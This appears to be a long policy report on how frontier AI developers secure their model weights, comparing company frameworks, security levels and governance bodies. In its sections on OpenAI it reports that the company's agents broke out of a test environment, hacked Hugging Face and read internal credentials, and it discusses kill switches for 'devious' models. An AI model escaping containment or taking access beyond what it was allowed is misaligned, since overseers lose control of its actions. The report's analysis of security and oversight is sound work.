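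OpenAI reported more progress on using AI for defence and on supporting research. By March 2025 it was using AI agents to help detect attacks and had funded 28 outside projects from more than a thousand applications. It also raised its maximum reward for reporting a serious flaw from $20,000 to $100,000. These programmes covered AI security in general, and OpenAI did not say how many of the projects concerned model weights. Its later cybersecurity action plan covers giving AI tools to defenders such as government agencies and power companies, but does not describe how OpenAI protects its own models.

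### Data centres abroad

When a data centre is in another country, the host government may have legal power over the site and its staff. OpenAI addressed this in May 2025 in a short paper on OpenAI for Countries, its programme of partnerships with foreign governments. OpenAI promised that nobody would get access to its models or information systems without its direct approval, that it would monitor everyone who had access, and that it would assess the risks before putting a new model in any location.

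The risk assessment is probably the strongest of these protections. OpenAI wrote that some advanced models might be incompatible with certain places, so it could decide not to send them there. A promise to give access only to approved people is weaker, because a spy or a government that seizes the building could get access without approval.

OpenAI also wrote that its protections included "hardware-backed security". It had used almost the same phrase in March about Stargate, its large data-centre project, but said then only that it was working with partners to adopt such practices. The phrase might mean confidential computing, but it might also mean a physical login key or a chip that stores passwords, so it does not show that the weights stay encrypted while a model is running. The paper has no technical details and mentions no outside checks. OpenAI wrote it while discussing these partnerships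 with US officials, including those in charge of export controls, and it had good reason to sound reassuring.

### Tighter secrecy in 2025

The Financial Times, relying on several unnamed people close to OpenAI, reported in July 2025 that the company had overhauled its internal security. According to SiliconANGLE's summary of the report, *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025), OpenAI had introduced fingerprint scans for sensitive areas, vetted staff more carefully and disconnected some systems from outside networks. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* adds that the company had tightened data centre entry rules and kept internal systems offline unless someone explicitly approved a connection.

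OpenAI had also divided its research into "tents". Only people admitted to a project could see its code and data or discuss it. During the development of o1, codenamed Strawberry, employees had to check that a colleague was in the tent before talking about the model. Because this limits how many employees know a method, it protects research secrets more than weights.

Tents also make it harder for researchers to help one another. "You either had everything or nothing," one person told the Financial Times, though the person also said that OpenAI had since become better at giving people access only to what they needed. Many technical workers in Silicon Valley are of Asian descent, and City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* raised the concern that fear of Chinese espionage could lead companies to treat them unfairly. It did not report a case of this at OpenAI.

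OpenAI began the security changes in 2024 and accelerated them after DeepSeek released its model in January 2025, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*. In June 2024, OpenAI had already described blocking unapproved internet connections from its research systems, and o1 also dates from that year. The press presented the changes largely as a response to DeepSeek, which OpenAI accused of distilling its models. Fingerprint scans would not have stopped distillation, and OpenAI reportedly added separate safeguards against it.

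OpenAI told the newspaper that it was investing heavily in security and was not responding to any particular breach. It did not publish its own account of the tents or the offline systems, so the evidence for them comes mostly from anonymous sources. That evidence fits what OpenAI had written about its plans, and disconnecting some systems is close to the flexible isolation it proposed in 2024.

### When the models got out

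In July 2026 OpenAI's own models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, a kind of isolation failure that OpenAI's 2024 post had not discussed. OpenAI then paused some of its training and announced new security protocols, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). The protocols included isolated testing environments and more monitoring for its most capable models, according to an article reproduced by Rep. Lieu's office.

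OpenAI had proposed isolation mainly to keep thieves out of a system and stop model weights from leaving it. The incident shows that, two years after OpenAI made isolation one of its six measures, at least one of its barriers against unapproved connections was weaker than the company believed. It doesn't show that anyone could have taken the weights from storage, because it involved a test environment.

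In 2024 OpenAI wanted to research remote switches that could cut off a data centre or wipe its data if someone broke in. Richard Ho, its head of hardware, later called for kill switches in the hardware so that people could still shut down the models themselves. "The models are really devious," he said in a speech that TechRadar reported under that headline. In July 2026, members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their models. A company could use such a switch only on machines it controls, so it could not shut down a stolen model running on a thief's machines.

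## Why did OpenAI appoint a former NSA director, and what has its safety committee done?

On 13 June 2024 OpenAI appointed Paul Nakasone, who had led the National Security Agency (NSA) until that February, to its board of directors and its new Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI said it wanted his cybersecurity experience. It also had reason to choose someone reassuring, because its best-known safety researchers had left a month earlier. The committee has since gained the power to halt a model's release, and its chair has testified that it formally requested a delay twice. There is no public record of a committee decision about protecting model weights.

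### The intrusion of early 2023

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details from a forum where employees discussed the company's latest technology. Executives told staff at an all-hands meeting that April and informed the board, according to Silicon UK's *Hacker Stole OpenAI Internal Documents*. The New York Times first reported the breach publicly on 4 July 2024.

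SecurityWeek's *Hacker Stole Secrets From OpenAI* reports that the hacker did not reach the systems OpenAI uses to build its models, and that the company said its source code and customer data were safe. OpenAI did not tell the public or the FBI, reasoning that it had lost no information about customers or partners and that the hacker seemed to be one person with no known link to a foreign government.

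On this account the weights were safe, but OpenAI lost some research secrets. Their value is unclear because nobody has published what the hacker read. The point about customers and partners is irrelevant to this loss. The point about the hacker is relevant, but OpenAI reached that conclusion without involving the FBI, which probably knows more about foreign hackers than a young company does.

Three months after telling its staff about an intrusion, OpenAI promised the White House that it would protect its model weights. In October 2023, it wrote publicly that it was investing in cybersecurity. It did not disclose the intrusion on either occasion.

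### Aschenbrenner's memo and dismissal

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in June 2024 that he had written an internal memo about OpenAI's security, which he thought was "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or key algorithmic secrets.

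Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* summarises his account of what happened next. The colleagues and leaders who read the memo mostly found it helpful. A few weeks later, OpenAI had a major security incident, and he sent the memo to a couple of board members. The board pressed the company's leaders about security, the leaders were unhappy with him, and human resources gave him a formal warning. According to a summary in *OpenAI #8* by the blogger thezvi, human resources also called worrying about Chinese espionage racist and unconstructive.

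OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. NDTV reported that he told Patel the "leak" was a brainstorming document on future safety and security measures that he had sent to three outside researchers for comment. He said that such sharing was normal at OpenAI and that he had removed anything sensitive. The company objected to a line about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028, which he considered already public. He also said the company told him it would have only warned him if not for the security memo.

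OpenAI did not respond to Transformer, but a spokeswoman told the New York Times that the concerns he had raised did not lead to his departure. She disputed his description of the company's security and said that OpenAI had dealt with the 2023 intrusion and told its board about it before he joined.

Her last point casts doubt on the usual story, reported by Fortune (2024) among others, that the intrusion led him to send his memo. He says he wrote the memo a few weeks before an incident at the company. If he had not yet joined when the hacker broke in, he was probably referring to a later incident, and OpenAI has not described one.

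Aschenbrenner and OpenAI gave conflicting accounts of whether he lost his job because of the memo, and both had something to gain from their version. OpenAI had a reputation to protect, while Aschenbrenner was about to become well known for a long essay on the future of AI, which he later turned into the investment thesis for a hedge fund, according to Fortune (2025). But OpenAI did not deny that he had warned it about security.

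### From the departures to the appointment

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, led the Superalignment team with Jan Leike. Both left in mid-May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Fortune (2024) reported that Leike accused the company of neglecting "safety culture and processes" in favour of "shiny products".

On 28 May the board formed the Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI (2024) named four directors as members: Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman, Sam Altman and Bret Taylor, who chaired both the board and the committee. Five senior employees joined them, including Matt Knight, the head of security. The committee had 90 days to review OpenAI's safeguards and make recommendations to the full board. OpenAI announced at the same time that it had begun training its next frontier model.

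At this stage the committee could only give advice. Altman was in an awkward position because he would help review the company he ran and then, as a director, help decide how to respond.

Nakasone joined 16 days later. Since 2018 he had led the NSA, which intercepts foreign communications and protects sensitive government systems, and US Cyber Command, the military's hacking and network defence force. In its announcement, OpenAI (2024) said security was central to its mission and that it had to protect its training supercomputers, its "sensitive model weights" and its customers' data. It also expected him to help it understand how AI could defend institutions such as hospitals, schools and banks.

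The appointment came six weeks after OpenAI proposed new protections for weights and eight days after it described the controls on its research systems. It was therefore one of a series of security announcements that began before the departures.

### Expertise, reassurance or surveillance

There is a strong case for Nakasone's appointment based on his expertise. He had warned about the theft of AI models while he was NSA director. Few people knew the national security community better, and RAND thought developers would probably need its help to defend against the most capable states.

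But OpenAI could get this kind of advice without giving anyone a board seat. It was already consulting Rob Joyce, who had led the NSA's cybersecurity work under Nakasone. A director can ask hard questions of the people who run a company's defences and back the head of security in arguments about money or inconvenience, which may be worth more than technical advice.

Others saw the appointment as an attempt at reassurance. The Associated Press article *OpenAI just beefed up its security credibility* (2024) discussed it alongside the disbanding of the safety team and the crisis of November 2023, when the previous board dismissed Altman and then lost power as he returned days later. The article described the new committee as a replacement for the safety team. This was misleading because the team did research, while the committee's directors reviewed the company's work part-time.

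The timing fits this reading, because Leike's criticism came a month before the appointment and Aschenbrenner's interview only days before. But companies often take months to recruit a director, and Nakasone had only been free to join a board since February, so OpenAI may have approached him before either man spoke out. The New York Times reported the intrusion three weeks after the appointment, so its report can't have prompted it, although OpenAI's leaders had known about the intrusion for more than a year.

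Edward Snowden, who leaked documents about NSA surveillance in 2013, was the harshest critic. "Do not ever trust OpenAI or its products," he wrote the next day, calling the appointment "a willful, calculated betrayal of the rights of every person on earth". He said there was "only one reason" to appoint an NSA director (Roytburg, 2024, *Edward Snowden eviscerates OpenAI's decision*), by which he presumably meant surveillance of ChatGPT users.

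Snowden offered no evidence beyond Nakasone's career. OpenAI did later move closer to the national security establishment and now has a contract with the Pentagon. This shows that a company can have commercial as well as defensive reasons for such ties, but it doesn't show that Nakasone arranged the contract or that OpenAI gave the government its users' conversations.

OpenAI probably chose Nakasone for his expertise, and it may have given him a board seat, rather than a consulting contract, to reassure people. There is much less evidence that surveillance was a motive.

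### The recommendations of September 2024

OpenAI published the committee's recommendations on 16 September 2024, three weeks after the 90 days ran out, and said it was adopting them. The largest change in OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) was to the committee. TIME reported that Altman, Taylor and the staff experts had left it. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University and had joined the board in August, became chair, and D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman stayed.

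The committee also gained the power to delay a model's release until OpenAI had addressed the committee's safety concerns. *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board* (Morris, 2024) contrasted this with the committee's earlier role of making recommendations. But OpenAI wrote that the committee would oversee launches "along with the full board", so it was unclear whether the committee could act alone. In a February 2025 paper for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) described the authority to delay a release as the committee's own.

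OpenAI called the new committee independent, but it was independent only of the company's managers. All its members were OpenAI directors, as Tech.co's *Sam Altman Leaves OpenAI's Safety Committee but Accountability Still Questioned* (2024) pointed out.

| Recommendation | What followed by October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Independent oversight | OpenAI changed the membership at once, and the committee has since delayed releases |
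| Tighter internal access to information | Press reports from 2025 describe it |
| More staff for round-the-clock security | OpenAI set no target that outsiders could check |
| An information-sharing centre for the industry | OpenAI said only that it was evaluating one |
| More openness about safety work | OpenAI kept publishing safety reports on new models, as it had before |
| More outside testing | The nonprofit METR helped to investigate a serious incident in 2026 |
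| A single framework for safety and security | OpenAI updated its main framework in April 2025, then added a narrower one in May 2026 |

The committee's recommendation on internal access is the most relevant to theft. OpenAI's research "tents", open only to approved employees, are a good example of what the committee wanted. But OpenAI had already used them while developing o1, and it released a preview of that model four days before publishing the recommendations. So the committee was at least partly endorsing work the company had already begun.

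The information-sharing centre would let AI companies warn one another about attacks. Anthropic had raised a similar idea in 2023. OpenAI wrote that it was "carefully evaluating" the development of such a centre, but did not commit to creating one. In July 2025, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for a government-led version, so the industry evidently still lacked one ten months after OpenAI's statement.

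OpenAI has made less progress on the single framework that the committee recommended. Its main policy for deciding whether a model is safe to release is the Preparedness Framework. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by legal advocates who opposed OpenAI's later restructuring, found that the company had not updated this policy since April 2025. OpenAI also has a narrower framework with different rules, the Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, which exists to comply with California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice.

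OpenAI's Preparedness Framework contained no security controls for models at its highest danger level, "critical", though the company had said it would add them before any model reached that level. It still hadn't changed the framework when it rated Astra, its flagship model of 2026, critical for hacking ability. OpenAI did list extra measures for Astra, including stronger protection and encryption for its weights. The advocates complain that OpenAI was improvising these measures when it should have had a standard ready, and on the published evidence they seem to be right.

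### What the attorneys general required

A nonprofit has controlled OpenAI since its founding. In October 2025 the company reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept a stake of about 26 per cent, worth $130 billion, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025).

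The attorneys general of California and Delaware could have opposed the change. They agreed not to, on conditions that OpenAI accepted in a memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025) and that appear in similar form in Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Several of them concern the committee:

- It belongs to the nonprofit, and the for-profit company can't take it over.
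- A contract gives it "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.
- It can require the company to reduce a risk, or halt a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.
- Its chair may not be a director of the for-profit company, but can attend that board's meetings and receives the same information as its directors.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and not what shareholders stand to gain.

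These conditions are much stronger than the White House commitments of 2023. California can take a dispute to court, and OpenAI must notify the state before materially changing the committee's authority.

Critics disagreed about how much this was worth. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because no one had seen it impose its values on the business. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who had helped organise opposition to the restructuring, counted the committee's power to halt releases and the mission-only rule as "silver linings", according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*.

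The conditions leave a gap on theft. The committee oversees security "with respect to model development and deployment", and OpenAI has not explained publicly what it thinks that covers. Storing the weights safely ought to count as part of development. But the power that both states spell out is to stop a release, which does little to prevent theft because the weights already exist by then. A model that OpenAI holds back still needs guarding, perhaps more than one it sells.

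### The committee's record in 2026

The best evidence that the committee uses its powers is Kolter's testimony in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. He said that the committee had "sort of formally requested" a delay twice, that its requests for more information had delayed other models, and that it had met no pushback. Sworn testimony is better evidence than a company blog post, but the advocates' review gives no dates or reasons for the delays, and they may have had nothing to do with lab security.

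The committee's part in the Hugging Face incident of July 2026 is harder to judge. According to Not For Private Gain, the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face also gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's internal systems and read hundreds of its stored credentials, which a human intruder would also look for. Employees had noticed agents exchanging messages in May. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required".

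OpenAI has not said whether anyone told the committee about these warnings. Either the committee lacked information it needed, or it had the warnings and failed to prevent the attack. OpenAI did say the committee would oversee the investigation. The company delayed another model in late September, citing concerns from its researchers, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026), so the committee's role in that decision is also unclear.

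The committee may also lack staff. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to support their oversight. Taylor, who still chairs both boards, testified that the for-profit company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". The committee can ask the company's security staff for information, but it would then be relying on the people whose work it is supposed to check.

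Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, joined the nonprofit's board and the safety committee in September 2026. Kolter is still chair. D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman are probably still members, although Christiano did not name his new colleagues.

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at about 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over three years. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to make this risk acceptable. His main worry is that AI systems will escape human control, so his arrival adds more to the committee's knowledge of that danger than to its knowledge of model theft.

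Christiano's appointment may also help OpenAI meet another of the states' conditions. By late October 2026, at least one director besides Kolter must serve only on the nonprofit's board. Raj reports in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* that Christiano is a non-voting observer on the for-profit company's board. He therefore seems to satisfy Delaware's wording, but California's memorandum calls for a "current" director, and he wasn't one in October 2025. Read strictly, the memorandum would require OpenAI to take another director off the company's board, though California may not insist on this.

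In early October 2026 the committee received a complaint much like Aschenbrenner's. OpenAI had just dismissed three safety employees, who addressed an open letter to the committee and two other advisory bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied leaking information to the press and said they had stayed within their jobs when working with outside organisations. Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. They wrote that the company was still working out its rules on outside contact at the time. They warned that the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to speak.

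Their letter gives only their side. If OpenAI believed the three had shared secrets improperly, it had a security reason to act, since employees can reveal research methods in conversation. But a company also relies on employees to report weak security, and they are less likely to do so if they can't tell which conversations might get them fired. The three asked OpenAI to set out clearly how its employees may work with outside safety organisations.

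## What have Google and the other large developers said about protecting weights?

Google published a framework for securing AI systems in June 2023, almost seven weeks before Anthropic proposed two-party control. The framework was mostly advice for other companies. In February 2025, Google first recommended a level of protection for models with particular dangerous abilities. It also said that following its own protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and xAI published their own policies that month. The industry's joint bodies have produced guidance since 2024, but none of it requires a developer to protect its weights.

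### The Secure AI Framework

Google launched its Secure AI Framework (SAIF) on 8 June 2023. It has six elements:

- build on existing security, for instance by adapting defences against older attacks that smuggle commands into a database
- watch AI systems for attacks, as a company already watches its other systems
- automate defences so that they keep pace with threats
- use consistent controls across the organisation
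- adjust those controls quickly as the company learns what works
- assess an AI system's risks as part of the business process around it

When Google introduced its Secure AI Framework, it gave four examples of risks specific to AI, in this order: "stealing the model", corrupting the training data, slipping malicious instructions into the text a model reads, and extracting confidential information from the training data. But the framework's six elements would apply just as well to companies that have no frontier weights to protect, such as a typical bank that uses a chatbot.

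SiliconANGLE's *Google releases Secure AI Framework to help companies protect AI models* (2023) described SAIF as a set of best practices for companies to implement. In its guide to implementing SAIF, Google first tells organisations to understand how they will use AI, assemble a team and give everyone an AI primer. This advice was presumably meant for organisations with less AI experience than Google. A later Google guide mentions security products that its cloud business was building around SAIF, so the framework also helped Google sell products.

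Google based the advice in SAIF on practices it had applied to its own software, but the 2023 version did not state how many Google employees could copy Gemini's weights or which attackers Google expected to stop. In April 2026 Google said, in very general terms, that it uses SAIF and its common security infrastructure to protect its own models.

### Which weights Google wanted to guard

In early 2024 the US Commerce Department asked for comments on the risks and benefits of openly available weights. Google had an interest in both sides of the question because it kept the weights of its Gemini models private but had just published those of Gemma, a family of models small enough to run on a laptop.

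Google argued in its *Response to Request for Comment* (2024) that the decision to publish weights should depend mainly on what a model can do, and that size is a poor guide because a small specialised model may be more dangerous in its field than a large general one. Google thought the benefits of many open models still significantly outweighed the risks. It also expected that some future models would have abilities, such as speeding up the development of hacking tools, that should create a "strong presumption" against publishing their weights. One possible rule was that a developer would first have to offer its most capable model through its own servers for an extended period without a major safety incident.

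Google gave several reasons for this caution, including that nobody can recall published weights and that it is hard to stop people from retraining an open model for malicious purposes. Both points apply equally to stolen weights. Google also noted that many precautions for open release, such as testing a model first or giving access in stages, depend on protecting the weights from the start of development. If someone steals the weights before the tests are finished, the developer loses control over whether and how they are released. Even a company that plans to give its models away therefore has a good reason to secure them.

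Google said less about its own defences. It developed and stored its models on its own infrastructure, with support from central security teams. It was also working on an internal framework that would sort frontier models into risk categories by expected performance and govern who could use or distribute their weights. A committee of experts would decide when to change a model's category or relax its protections.

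### Google DeepMind's first levels

Seven weeks later, on 17 May 2024, Google DeepMind, the company's AI lab, published the *Frontier Safety Framework*, a policy with a similar structure. It set "critical capability levels", which are abilities that could make a model dangerous without extra protection. One was helping a non-expert develop a known biological threat. Another was automating the whole process of AI research at a fraction of the cost of human labour.

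Google DeepMind planned to test its models often enough to get a warning before they reached a threshold. Semafor's article *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models* described the framework as "light on technical details" about these tests. The tests also determine when a model needs stronger security.

The first version also had five security levels of Google's own, with rough equivalents on the scale in RAND's interim report:

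| Google's level | What it would involve | RAND equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ordinary industry practice, such as multifactor login | None given |
| 1 | Limited access to the raw weights of the most valuable models | About level 3 |
| 2 | Nobody outside the core research team can reach the weights alone, with exceptions for business need | Level 3 to 4 |
| 3 | Developers reach the weights only from hardened workstations that keep detailed logs | About level 4 |
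| 4 | People generally can't reach the weights at all, even with a colleague's approval | About level 5 |

These levels give more detail about insider access than most of what other developers had published. At level 2, members of the core research team could still reach the weights on their own. Level 3 would require them to use tamper-resistant machines, and level 4 would remove their access. Level 4 also included confidential computing on TPUs, the AI chips Google designs. OpenAI had asked chip makers for such hardware two weeks earlier, whereas Google could build some of it itself.

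Google DeepMind did not assign a security level to any capability. It promised to do so later, and aimed to have its framework working by early 2025. If a model neared a threshold before its protections were ready, the lab would either pause development or deployment or adopt "additional protocols" such as more precise tests, so it had not committed to pausing.

### Security levels from 2025

Google DeepMind updated its Frontier Safety Framework on 4 February 2025 to match capabilities to security levels. It replaced its own five levels with RAND's. The lab has since revised the framework twice, in September 2025 and April 2026.

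| What the model can do | February 2025 | September 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | SL2 | SL2 | SL2+ |
| Help with serious cyberattacks | SL2 | SL2 | SL2+ |
| Manipulate people's beliefs and behaviour on a dangerous scale | Not covered | SL2 | SL2+ |
| Substantially speed up AI progress | SL3 | SL3 | SL3 |
| Fully automate AI research | SL4 | SL4 | SL4 |

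The exact thresholds changed between versions. For example, the last row referred to the whole AI research process in February 2025, but from September it referred to the work of any team at Google that improves AI capabilities.

Google follows RAND's goals for each security level, but not its lists of concrete measures. This is a fair use of RAND's work, since RAND said the lists were not a formal standard. But it leaves outsiders with less to check, because it is easier to look for a particular control than to judge whether a company's defenses would stop a crime syndicate.

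SL2 seems low for a model that could help someone cause mass casualties. It should stop a lone professional hacker, but not a crime syndicate or an employee with access. Google DeepMind reasoned in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) that the people who would gain most from such a model have few resources, so they are unlikely to be able to steal it. But the thief and the user can be different people. A criminal group might steal the weights to sell them or demand a ransom, and then publish them. Critics made a similar objection when Anthropic narrowed its rule on insiders in May 2025. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard for this kind of model still covered organised cybercrime groups, which SL2 does not.

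Google argued that AI will help people defend against hacking as well as carry it out, so the net harm from a theft is unclear and may not justify security that slows research. It recommended more protection for models that speed up AI research because a thief with enough computing power could use them to build more dangerous models. Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) adds that the spread of such models could make it hard for society to adapt to the pace of AI development.

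SL4, the highest level Google recommends, might not stop the most capable states if they made the theft a top priority. Those states are among the few thieves with enough computing power to make full use of a model that automates AI research. The first version of Google's recommendations included a level comparable to RAND's SL5, but RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could reach SL5 yet, so Google may have thought SL4 was the highest realistic level.

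The main increase was from SL2 to SL2+ in April 2026. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes SL2+ as RAND's SL2 with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. Examples include a dedicated insider-risk team, background checks, simulated attacks by skilled intruders and a round-the-clock response team. RAND's SL3 covers roughly the same attackers.

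Google still distinguishes SL2+ from SL3. Its examples for SL3 add measures to stop any one person from accessing weights alone and to keep data from leaving. So Google doesn't specifically recommend two-party control or an egress limit until a model speeds up AI research. Anthropic reported using both in 2025 for a model that might help amateurs make biological weapons. Google may well use these controls anyway, since it writes that its security "may commonly exceed" its recommendations.

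Google calls SL2+ a recommendation for the whole field, and it can accept a model with less protection if it judges that protection adequate. The newsletter frontierrisk therefore slightly overstated Google's position when it wrote, in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, that the lab "commits to" the higher standard.

It is hard to tell which recommendations already apply. The blogger thezvi noted in *Gemini 4 Argon* that Google's October 2026 assessment of its newest model could not rule out various thresholds. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, so Google probably does not think the model needs SL3. None of the headings in the 217-page report's chapter on mitigations is about protecting weights. Google says in the framework that it simulates attacks to test its security infrastructure and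 uses the results to make improvements, but the framework doesn't include those results or the security level Google has reached.

### Does it help if only one company does it?

Google DeepMind has argued since February 2025 that weight security is a collective-action problem. If one company guards a dangerous model's weights well but its competitors don't, a thief can steal a similar model from one of them, and the public is not much safer.

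Suppose five developers have equally dangerous models, and each has a 20 per cent chance of losing its weights in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them loses its weights that year is 67 per cent. If one developer cuts its own risk to 2 per cent, the overall chance falls only to 60 per cent. If all five do so, it falls to 10 per cent.

Google DeepMind went further in its February 2025 framework, writing that its adoption of the protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". Taken literally, this allowed Google to stop following its own framework because a competitor was careless. Google did not say how many competitors would have to fall short or who would decide. If every developer sets the same condition, they can all wait for someone else to act first.

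The example above supports asking other companies to improve, but it gives Google little reason to do less itself, because one developer acting alone still reduces the risk by seven percentage points. The argument for doing less is even weaker for a company ahead of its competitors. If only one developer has a model with some dangerous ability, a thief can't get it anywhere else, so the public gets the full benefit of that developer's security until someone catches up. Google would also lose its investment if Gemini were stolen, so it has a commercial reason to protect the model whatever its competitors do.

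Google's position makes more sense if strong security is very expensive or greatly slows research, because a careful company might then fall behind while careless ones build the most dangerous models. Google repeatedly mentions "costs to innovation" but does not estimate them. Anthropic used a similar argument for its revised policy in 2026.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025 drops the sentence about its adoption depending on others, but adds a test that may have a similar effect. Google can judge a model's security adequate if it matches or exceeds the security of "other models with similar capabilities or risk profiles", even if it falls short of the recommended level. Google can also judge the security adequate if it decides that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks.

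The test makes sense when anyone can already download an equally capable model, because stealing Google's model would add little danger. The European Union's code of practice has a similar exemption. But the test also covers private models that have poor security and haven't been stolen. Two developers with equally weak defences could each call their own adequate by pointing to the other's. Google didn't say whether it would compare its security with that of the best-protected model, the worst-protected or the average.

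The September 2025 version also dropped a passage in the February version saying that Google might pause development if it lacked adequate protections. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) described the September version as the lab's "most comprehensive approach yet" in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*. This is true of the risks it covers and how it assesses them, but Google's commitment to secure its own weights was still highly conditional. The April 2026 version kept the test and added "mitigations already in place" as another possible basis for calling security adequate.

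### Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and xAI

Safety policies of this kind had become common by early 2025. METR (2025) compared the policies of 12 developers and checked each for measures to prevent unauthorised access to the weights. Many of the companies had promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish a policy before the Paris summit of February 2025, so several policies appeared within days of one another.

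In its *Frontier Governance Framework* (February 2025), Microsoft says that it will protect a model against most cybercrime groups and insiders if the model poses a high risk of helping with weapons or cyberattacks, or of acting autonomously in dangerous ways. This level of protection is close to RAND's SL3. The measures include encrypting the weights, limiting who can access them and having testers try to steal them. For models that pose a critical risk, Microsoft expects to need hardened workstations and physical limits on bandwidth, but says that these practices need more work.

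Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* (February 2025) covers models that could help with weapons of mass destruction or offensive hacking, or that could automate AI research. Amazon promises to stop unauthorised people from reaching the weights or removing a model's safeguards. To do this, it relies heavily on the security of its cloud business, including encryption and the Nitro system. Unlike Google, Amazon doesn't match its thresholds to RAND's security levels, so it is harder to tell how strong an attacker Amazon expects to stop.

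Meta has published the weights of many of its models, so its *Frontier AI Framework* (February 2025) treats security mainly as a question of which models to hold back. If a model would make a catastrophic cyberattack or a chemical or biological attack significantly easier, Meta says it will not release the model and will limit access to a core research team, with protections against hacking. If the model could uniquely enable such an attack, Meta says it will stop development and limit access to a small number of experts. At this higher level, where theft would be most dangerous, Meta promises to prevent it only as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable.

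xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes the Grok models. In a draft policy of February 2025 it said that it intended to have security good enough to stop a motivated attacker outside government from stealing its critical model information. By August, in its *Risk Management Framework*, it said that it had such security for Grok. This is an unusually direct claim, since Anthropic and Google wrote more cautiously about what their defences could do. But xAI gave very little detail to support it, and the claim leaves out foreign governments. xAI has also published the weights of some older Grok models after replacing them with better ones.

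### The joint bodies

If weight security is a collective problem, companies need a way to solve it together. At least three organisations could help, but all of them depend on companies choosing to act.

The Frontier Model Forum, the frontier developers' own industry body, published a short paper in July 2024 on the basic security practices that frontier developers should follow and adapt to AI. Google cites the Forum's later technical reports among the works that informed its own framework. In March 2025, the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying model capabilities. The agreement may help a developer learn about an attack on a competitor, but it doesn't require any member to reach a particular level of security, and outsiders can't see how much the companies share.

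The Coalition for Secure AI, a broader effort, started in July 2024 under OASIS Open, a technical standards organisation. Its founding sponsors included Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI. Its first working groups covered the software supply chain, preparing security teams for AI and managing AI risks. It has published guidance on subjects such as signing model files, which helps against tampering more than theft. In 2025 Google gave the coalition the data behind SAIF's map of AI risks. The coalition's work, like SAIF, is aimed mostly at the many organisations that use AI, and following it is voluntary.

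The SL5 Task Force, which began in 2025, has a much narrower focus. It is trying to work out how a developer could withstand attacks by the most capable states, so that designs are ready if a company or government decides it needs them. The group brings together people from AI companies and the security community. In late 2025 it released early draft recommendations on machines, networks, buildings, staff and suppliers. They are voluntary, and some would require changes that a company can't make quickly, such as redesigning its data centres.

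## What did the companies ask of the US government in 2025?

In March 2025 Anthropic asked the Trump administration for eight measures on lab security, including classified briefings and new technical standards. OpenAI and Google asked for less on security, and both wanted federal law to override state laws on frontier models. The administration's AI Action Plan, published that July, covers several of the same subjects but places no security duties on developers.

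On 6 February, the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy had invited comments. It wanted ideas for a plan to "sustain and enhance America's AI dominance", according to NITRD's *Comments Received in Response to*, the official page for the replies. Thousands of companies, groups and individuals responded.

The companies wrote their filings knowing the administration's attitude to AI safety. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* noted that Vice President JD Vance had just told a summit in Paris that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". The filings therefore show what the companies thought this government might give them, which may be less than they wanted.

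### The requests side by side

Anthropic (2025) wrote to the government on 6 March and gave lab security its own section. A week later, OpenAI submitted proposals signed by Lehane (2025), its vice president for global affairs, and Google submitted its *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025). Both companies spread their points on security among other subjects.

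| Subject | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
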